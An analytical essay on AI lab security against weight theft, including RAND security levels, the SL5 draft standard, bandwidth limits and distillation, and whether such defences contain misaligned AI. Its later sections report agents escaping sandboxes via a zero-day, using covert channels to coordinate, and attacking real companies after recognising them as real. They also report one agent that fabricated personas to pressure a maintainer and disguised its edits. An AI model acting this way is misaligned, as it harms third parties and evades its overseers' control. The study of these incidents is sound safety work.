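On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered this well below what they would need against a highly capable state such as China.

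Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because many of the measures that separate SL3 from SL2 are invisible from outside. A reviewer cannot easily tell how many employees can reach the weights or how well the copying restrictions work. But access to the internal systems could also have lowered the rating. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

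Anthropic's own risk report supports the point that matters most for premise 2, that the company has not reached SL4. In August, the company described sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers using new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current protections. It said that no leading developer, itself included, meets that bar, and Faisal notes that it says it is investing heavily to get there. Anthropic's critics agree that it has not reached SL4, though they and the company disagree about whether it has fully reached SL3.

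The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also makes "just below SL3" more believable. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3, so a lab that can stop the syndicates but not a well-placed employee meets only part of SL3's requirements. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly estimated that the leading companies' security was broadly equivalent to SL3. None of these ratings establishes Google DeepMind's level.

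A few incidents from 2026 suggest that the companies still have trouble with basic security. In March, Anthropic accidentally published information about its Mythos Preview model and then source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

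OpenAI also had a breach in September, when three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke in with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme. The programme is a good sign in one respect, since RAND recommends them from SL2 upwards. But the team was far smaller than an OC5 operation, which has 1,000 people.

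These incidents are weaker evidence about how well labs guard their weights. The contractors could send questions to Mythos Preview and read its answers, but they never had the weights. A lab could have careless contractors and leaky websites while guarding its weights well. Still, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that more advanced measures need good basic security to work, and an attacker who gets into one part of a company has a better chance of reaching the rest.

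Rosen told the Financial Times that to improve its security, a lab would need to isolate its systems from outside networks, control its suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She also thought that companies would benefit from the US government's classified threat assessments and expertise (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The changes she listed could slow down work on new models, which helps explain why labs have not already made them.

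### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of weight theft. Bengio and colleagues found none a year earlier. The closest cases remain the leaks from Meta and Mistral.

This record is less reassuring than it sounds. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that the most advanced intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. A state that stole a model would want to use it quietly, and the victim might not know about the theft or might prefer not to disclose it.

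Suppose someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and that only one in five such thefts would be public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 26 percent. The lack of reported thefts is much better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and so would be more likely to reveal the theft.

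### How fast are the labs climbing?

The SL5 Task Force's three-year target falls in 2028 or 2029, so labs would have to go up two security levels in two or three years to meet it.

It is hard to say how fast the labs have climbed so far, because there are no comparable ratings from 2024. The nearest thing to a baseline is a finding by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June of that year that Gladstone had found pitiful protection against espionage at some leading labs.

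If this meant SL2, and the labs have now just about reached SL3, they have moved up one level in two and a half years. At the same pace, they would reach SL5 around the end of 2031, two or three years after the task force's target.

I don't put much weight on this estimate, since the steps between levels are so unequal. Going from SL2 to SL3 means stopping attackers with a budget of $1 million, up from $10,000. Going from SL3 to SL5 means being ready for attackers with $1 billion and tools that only a few governments have seen. A lab can reach SL3 mostly by applying known methods carefully, but some of the equipment needed for SL5 didn't exist in 2024.

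On the other hand, labs don't have to finish one level before starting the next. RAND advises labs in a hurry to begin early on whatever will take longest, and Anthropic already has at least one SL4 measure in place. The companies are also rich enough to go faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a funding round in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The largest security budget in RAND's table, $1 billion, would be about 0.1 percent of that.

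The levels also become harder to meet as attackers get better tools, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops. A lab that changed nothing after 2024 would have become less secure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A lab that can't repair its systems that quickly may fall below SL3 even if it keeps all its defences.

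Anthropic expects the problem to get worse for three reasons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post summarising the company's report. The company is adding computers at several providers, some with better security than others, so attackers have more places to try. AI is improving faster than defences. And as labs get better at stopping people from copying models through their answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

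The labs' security improvements since 2024 are therefore modest evidence for premise 2. They suggest that labs can build defences against criminals while still releasing new models quickly. Nobody has yet shown that a lab can do the same against a state, and the task force would still have to persuade companies to use SL5 once it was available.

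## How a data centre could keep weights from leaving

No lab has shown that it can protect its weights from a determined state, but there is a good technical argument that one could. Anyone who steals weights over a network has to move a very large file out of the building, and engineers can limit how much data leaves it. A strict enough limit can keep the weights inside even after a spy has broken in.

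### Brundage's argument

Brundage wrote his essay in reply to people he calls "security doomers". They think that labs can't protect AI from the ablest states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes a lot to them. An attacker only has to succeed once, AI companies rely on software and equipment from many suppliers, and employees grumble about even standard precautions. He therefore suggests protecting less. A lab that tried to keep all its product plans, customer records and research ideas from a state would probably fail, but it might succeed with the weights alone. His argument goes roughly like this:

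1. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. Cables can carry that much data quickly, but engineers can also put speed limits on them.
2. Hardly anyone needs the file itself. Customers and most researchers only need the model's answers.
3. Answers are small and come in predictable formats. A lab can let approved kinds of queries and responses through, up to a set volume each day, and have people examine anything else.
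4. The lab can therefore make the exits too narrow for the weights and still get useful work out of the model.

Most thieves get in by exploiting faulty software or deceiving employees. Brundage wants stealing weights to be more like breaking into a deep vault. He points out that people closely guard nuclear weapons and the master keys behind internet encryption, yet still use them. In his sketch of a secure data centre, several people must approve any transfer of the weights. Devices at both ends of each cable pass only certain kinds of data, and guards watch anyone who goes near the chips. Well-funded testers repeatedly try to break in. A lab could apply all these measures to its most sensitive models and far fewer to the others.

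Brundage aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than training an equivalent one. This is easier than making theft impossible, but it gets harder as training costs rise. He expects training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. If training a model cost $5 billion, a state could save money by spending $2 billion to steal it.

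The third step is the least certain. Brundage says outsiders can sometimes steal parts of a model through a badly designed API, though he thinks engineers can solve this. He also wrote in March 2025 that confidential computing, which is hardware protection for weights in use on a chip, did not yet work for full-size models. He had seen no argument that secure but useful systems were impossible. That is a fair reply to pessimists, but a lab would still need a design for such a system.

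### The task force's design

The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. They want a lab that has made these preparations to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed, although according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

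The design starts with a separate network on which the lab develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. This network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a spy who finds a flaw in one would still have to get past the other.

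The rooms that house the network follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an employee in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

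The weight enclaves sit within the network and hold the weights and the few systems that work on them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building. Its computers run only code that the lab has tested and signed with a cryptographic key, and programmers can't write and run code there on the spot. Metal-shielded racks cut the power of stray radio signals from the equipment by a factor of ten billion, so a spy outside can't learn much by intercepting them.

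The rules are looser on the rest of the network. Researchers can try out new code there, and AI models can run their own experiments inside confined environments. This is a sensible compromise, since reviewing every experimental program by hand would leave a lab with far less time for research.

The draft also requires a new kind of protection inside the accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. An accelerator normally sits in an ordinary computer, called the host, and a hacker who controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to prevent this. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt any data before sending it out, even to the chip next to it. It would also run only signed code, and might erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

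Labs can't yet buy chips that do all this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of their protection, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Signed code may not be enough either, because an intruder might combine permitted operations to leak data. Chip makers need years to add security features, so labs have to ask for them well before a chip goes into production.

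Other experts also consider this work unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society about what the field should do next. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest clearance. This makes it harder for a foreign agency to steal the weights by recruiting a single employee.

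The last defence is a device like the one RAND lists at SL4, which physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The other measures work by keeping intruders out or catching them, but the limit works "even if attempts go undetected", because someone who secretly controls every computer in the enclave still can't send data out faster than the device allows.

Thiergart and colleagues note that the network limit only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs the lab needs to send out. They also allow staff to carry data out on encrypted drives when the lab has to move more than the limit permits. A drive that holds an entire model fits in a pocket, and the network limit can't stop someone from carrying it out. For these transfers, the lab depends on its guards, its two-person rule and the secrecy of its encryption keys.

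### Three problems the draft leaves open

A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough. Under the draft, jobs are sorted into five levels of sensitivity, and employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. But a company can't search government intelligence files, and privacy laws in states such as California may restrict how closely it can monitor people. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need classified contracts or new legal powers. Brundage says it isn't practical to require a government clearance for everyone at a leading US lab, because many of the most important employees aren't citizens. Weight enclaves help by reducing the number of people who need the strictest vetting, though a state would then know whom to target.

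A second difficulty is that nobody is sure a connection between distant buildings can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The draft already forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers between them have to be carried on physical drives. That could rule out training one model across several sites, since computers training a model together normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that each site might train separately and exchange results by courier once a day, but they call the idea speculative. If it doesn't work, a lab will have to fit each training run into one building or accept weaker security during training.

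An air gap blocks connections, but the lab still has to bring in text to train its models and software for its developers, and a spy could hide something harmful in either. For example, a few thousand doctored documents might teach a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase. The draft requires the lab to hold all incoming data in a separate area, scan it automatically and have people review at least some of what the scanner flags. It acknowledges that the best available scanners can't reliably catch sophisticated attacks and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs. Still, a corrupted model could not send out its weights any faster than the hardware allows, so bad data threatens the lab's research more than it threatens the secrecy of the weights.

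### How strict the limit has to be

The draft doesn't set a number for the limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants to keep a thief from getting a full copy. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out a full copy using the whole connection, and how much ordinary text the same connection could carry. Text is measured in tokens, the short pieces of words that language models read and write, at four bytes each.

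| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Tokens that can leave per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 27 trillion |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 2.7 billion |
| 500 kilobits per second | About 1 year | 1.35 billion |
| 25 kilobits per second | About 20 years | 68 million |

Without a limit on outgoing data, an attacker could copy the entire model over a fast data-centre connection within half an hour. Making the theft take twenty years would require a limit of less than half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

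A popular chatbot, by comparison, might send out a trillion tokens a day, or 4 terabytes, which is twice the size of the model. Its connection would have to carry about 370 megabits per second on average, so a thief with full control of it could copy the weights in 12 hours. A thief who could use only 1 percent of the traffic without attracting attention would still finish in 50 days. Any limit on outgoing data that is high enough to serve that many customers is therefore too high to protect the weights.

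The draft avoids this problem by keeping the public off the network. A lab that followed it would have to serve its customers from somewhere else, with a model whose theft would matter less. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to accept this once AI can do most AI research, because their best models may then earn more doing research inside the company than answering the public's questions.

A company could still do a lot of work under a strict limit. At 500 kilobits per second, 5,000 employees could each receive about 180,000 words a day, far more than anyone can read. At 25 kilobits per second, each could receive about 9,000 words a day, which is enough for most written answers but not for many images or large datasets. A model could also prove theorems, rank possible drugs or look for flaws in code, since a short report can be very valuable.

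Automated research is more difficult, even though it is the use the draft mainly addresses. If each AI agent wrote 100 tokens a second and sent all of them out of the enclave, the one-year limit would be enough for about 156 agents, and the twenty-year limit for only eight. A lab might want thousands. It can't simply move the agents' experiments into the enclave, because only signed code may run there.

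Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the agents' reasoning inside and sending out only the results. The best model could also write a general plan for less capable models outside to carry out. If only one token in a hundred had to leave, the one-year limit would support about 15,600 agents. That might be realistic for agents that think for a long time and then propose an experiment, but less so for agents that constantly write code and read error messages.

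The lab also has to add up the limits on all its enclaves. If ten of them held the same model and each could send 500 kilobits per second, an intruder who controlled all ten could take a different part of the file from each and have the whole file in about five weeks. Keeping fewer copies therefore helps almost as much as slowing the connections.

A single set of weights may not need twenty years of protection. If the computing power needed to match a model keeps halving every eight months, training an equally capable one three years later will take about a twenty-third as much. A limit of about 170 kilobits per second would make the theft take three years, by which time many rivals might prefer to train their own model. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves can compress weights before sending them, so a safe limit has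 to be stricter than these figures suggest.

The arithmetic therefore supports Brundage's third step, and so the hope that labs can stop the most capable attackers, when a lab uses a model internally, runs few copies and has a modest flow of text. It gives little support for a model that serves millions of people, generates video or trains across distant sites. Such models also bring in most of a lab's revenue today.

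### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Even if no weights left, rivals could learn how the lab built its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", and a limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect it. One of their examples is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. Its inventors published it, but if they had kept it secret, someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

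With help from 20 experts, the researchers found 44 methods of stealing insights, most of which also work against weights. Six are new, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts thought even amateurs could use some of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords. They worried most about methods that work through people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much.

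The study sets out five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. At the first two, a lab mostly follows good business practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the third, it labels documents by sensitivity and watches its staff for suspicious behaviour. At the fourth, it uses soundproof rooms, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. It may also plant false information to trace leaks. At the fifth, researchers can't work on the protected ideas from home and may have to live on site, and nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive areas.

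That last rule could seriously damage the research it is supposed to protect, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed on the drawbacks of the top levels and the security they would add, but disagreed on whether the added security was worth the drawbacks. A lab could reasonably choose different levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second.

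Brundage would probably agree with that choice. He thinks most algorithmic secrets would cost too much to protect, and that they matter less than weights because a thief needs computing hardware to use them. The thief would also need data and skilled engineers to turn a stolen training method into the working model that stolen weights provide at once.

But a method can be more valuable than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards. The need for hardware is a real obstacle for a criminal gang, but much less of one for a state with its own data centres and AI companies.

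### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's, doesn't even require a break-in.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since late 2024 and had made distillation the core of their strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies spread their requests across many accounts and cloud providers, and some of the resellers they used hid who was sending the requests, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

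Moonshot was one of the six. The agencies allege that it distilled 18 US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, some of a closed model's abilities are now in a file that anyone can download.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude models to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributes more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, more than 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and more than 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its records. The US agencies acknowledge that distillation is a common and legitimate technique when the original model's owner allows it.

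People disagree about how good distilled copies are. Brundage thought in 2025 that some commentators exaggerated the effect of distillation. He pointed out that even if DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model to make R1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that companies that depend on distillation can't count on reliable models as US labs get better at blocking it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him). Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements in reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

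These views are compatible, since a copy can be worse than the original and still be much better than what the rival could have built alone. A copy can also be more dangerous than the original because the original's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

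A bandwidth limit strict enough to protect the weights would not prevent this. If each of Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges produced a 1,000-token answer, they would total about 1.6 gigabytes, which a connection limited to 500 kilobits per second could carry in about seven hours.

Restricting who can query the model works better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. A model on the SL5 network would have the same advantage, though a spy could still steal its answers. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the things a lab must protect.

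For models on public sale, labs have to rely on catching and hindering people who try to copy them. A lab that sells access to its best model has to answer questions from strangers, some of whom will be working for its rivals. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, asks some users to prove their identity and shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning. These measures have had some success. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but it then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to other accounts.

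## Whether defences against spies also hold the AI

Thiergart and colleagues, who are designing the strictest defences, cautiously support premise 3, that what stops spies also stops the AI. Their SL5 draft treats a misaligned AI as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They think the measures against it "substantially overlap" with those against states. But the draft includes no measure aimed specifically at a misaligned AI, and they expect later versions to deal with that threat more directly.

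How well defences against spies also contain an AI depends on what the AI does. A model that tries to copy its own weights out of a building faces much the same obstacles as a thief, but one that misuses a connection it already has may not face any of them.

### What each defence can stop

The table gives a rough judgement of how well the main defences would work against a foreign spy and the two kinds of AI failure.

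| Defence | Spy stealing the weights | AI copying out its own weights | AI acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit on outgoing data | Strong | Strong | Weak, since commands are tiny |
| Air gap | Strong, except against carried drives | Strong, with the same exception | Strong outside the lab, weak inside it |
| Restricted access to weights, with two people approving | Strong | Strong if both are human | Weak, since few harmful actions need the weights |
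| Staff vetting | Useful | Useful only against human helpers | Very little use |
| Signed code | Strong | Strong if reviewers understand the code | Partial, since an AI can misuse approved programs |
| Guards and shielded rooms | Strong | Useful only against human helpers | Very little use |
| Monitoring | Useful, though spies hide | Useful | Useful if it can block actions in time |

The limit on outgoing data is the best argument for premise 3, because it works the same way whoever is sending the data. But even at 25 kilobits per second, a limit so strict that sending out a 2-terabyte model would take about twenty years, about 270 megabytes can leave each day. That is enough for 135,000 harmful commands a day, if each takes up two kilobytes.

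The damage those commands could do depends on which computers they can reach. In the SL5 design, the weight enclaves sit inside an air-gapped network, so an AI could not attack a hospital or a bank. It could still ruin an experiment or weaken the lab's security software. AI-run experiments take place outside the enclaves, which keeps them away from the weights but puts them on the same network as the lab's other research. The air gap protects against all three threats better than any other defence, but a lab that uses one has to give up the outside connections its customers pay for.

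Vetting works badly on an AI, which has no debts, relatives or former employers to investigate. The nearest equivalent is to test a model's behaviour before giving it access. One round of tests covers every copy of the model, an advantage over interviewing employees one at a time. But every copy also shares any fault the tests miss, so a lab that requires two approvals should not count two copies as two people.

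If an enclave runs only signed code, a spy who breaks in can't run hacking tools there, because the lab has not approved them. But an AI agent may have written a program that the lab does approve. Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reviewers may approve code they don't understand, and the signature proves only that nobody has changed it since.

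### How an AI agent differs from a spy

A spy usually starts outside the lab or with the access of one recruited employee, whereas an AI agent starts inside, often with permission to change the lab's software. A foreign agency might need years to gain that much access.

Agents also work in large numbers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes took part in unauthorised activity during one week of July 2026. RAND's strongest category of attacker has about 1,000 people. Comparing the numbers alone overstates the agents' strength, since a state operation can last for years and these agents sometimes got in each other's way. But a lab can start another thousand agents in minutes, much faster than any intelligence agency can recruit spies.

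Counterintelligence officers look for motives, such as money trouble or sympathy for another country. An AI agent can do damage without any motive beyond finishing its work. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that attacked real companies while trying to complete an exercise. Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, so a search for disloyalty would not have found anything.

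For premise 3, the most important difference between a spy and an AI is that a spy has to get something out of the lab. Defences against theft therefore concentrate on the exits and on large files moving towards them. But an AI agent with permission to use the internet can delete a stranger's records or break into a stranger's server without taking any of the lab's secrets.

A lab can do some things with a model that no security service can do with a suspected spy. It can pause every copy at once, put the model in the same situation a thousand times and read the reasoning that the model writes as it works. That reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and training on it might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's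 training runs had included it by accident.

### A sealed box that broke

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a box the company had tried to seal. OpenAI was testing how well several models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had reduced the safeguards it uses for the public. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, and the most capable was an internal research model the company never meant to release.

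The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install programs through a shared service. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company uses to watch for intruders. They also became administrators of one of the company's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

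Both the isolation and the human response to early signs of trouble failed. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving messages for each other in the shared service since 12 May. This was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. One OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in the service in early July did not know about the messages or did not see their importance. The company rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages.

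OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company has since found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's account does not mention any loss of weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were looking for test answers. If they had spent those days trying to reach the weights instead, it is unclear whether the defences would have held.

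The incident also shows how agents can start working together without a recruiter or a plan. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents that were stuck asked others for help. One wrote that it should not attack an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold, so their absence during the incident probably mattered a great deal.

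Afterwards, OpenAI encrypted the internal model and cut off researchers' access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tool use. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

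The case gives premise 3 some support. The agents used a zero-day, as a skilled spy might. An SL5 air gap would have kept them from reaching Hugging Face, because the shared service would have had no route to the internet. The gap would have done less to protect OpenAI's research cluster, which would have been on the company's side of it.

### A box left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents, all of which involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps evaluate its models. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude didn't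 have to break out of the test environment to reach those systems.

In each test, Claude was told to break into a machine on a made-up network and find a hidden piece of information. In one, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, a model called Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

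In another test, Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

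In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

Claude did not copy its weights out in any of these cases, and Anthropic says that the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems. The weights were never at risk, but Claude still attacked other organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

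At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it blamed both. It acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the set-up of the test environment. It also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

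The layers Anthropic has added since are meant for an AI already inside. A monitor now watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. Outside testers have to cut off the internet by default and check that the environment is isolated before every test. They should also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, so they can repair any weakness it finds. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox. It did find that staff had made mistakes in setting up some sandboxes and that models had used those mistakes, though without compromising anything outside.

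OpenAI has reported similar trouble with outside testers. It said two of its testing partners had found its models reaching the public internet and going beyond the limits of their tests, in incidents separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

### Boxes opened on purpose

The sandbox worked as intended in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

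AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is far higher than the one Anthropic found in its own tests, but AISI used a single hard challenge and gave the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means.

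In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real harm from any of the 19 actions. But AISI warned that several attempts had come close to causing harm, and that alert people had stopped them where no technical barrier would have.

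The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI reports no loss of weights. The case is the clearest evidence against premise 3 because AISI's barrier protected everything it was meant to, yet the agents used the permitted connection to target third parties.

An ordinary security alarm eventually helped. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The same alarm might have caught a spy, but an agent can do a lot of damage in three days. AISI now requires its researchers to justify giving a test internet access, and it is building monitors that can block actions during a test.

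OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is more worrying in one respect, because its researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

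The agent read public and non-public files, including parts of the portal's program files and settings. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Nothing in the public account suggests that any weights left OpenAI.

The agent needed the internet for its work, so it did not break out of a box here. OpenAI relied on the agent to respect other people's limits and ran it without the safeguards that public models have. The portal's own security was the last barrier, and it failed too. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because a few web requests look much like the research OpenAI had asked for.

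OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the report to a public address for security problems, where staff read it the next day. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who thought the slow detection was the main lesson. He argued that if a lab this rich can't see what its own agent is doing to someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

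Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and ordered an urgent review, which was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The government has also set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Using a model without stealing it

People can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. In the April 2026 case, contractors got a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Nobody took the weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks, according to The Next Web. The defences protected the weights, but the contractors could still use the model outside their assigned work and without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem only from an outside tip.

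eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* describes reports from the same month that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier. This may be the same case, though Anthropic has not confirmed that.

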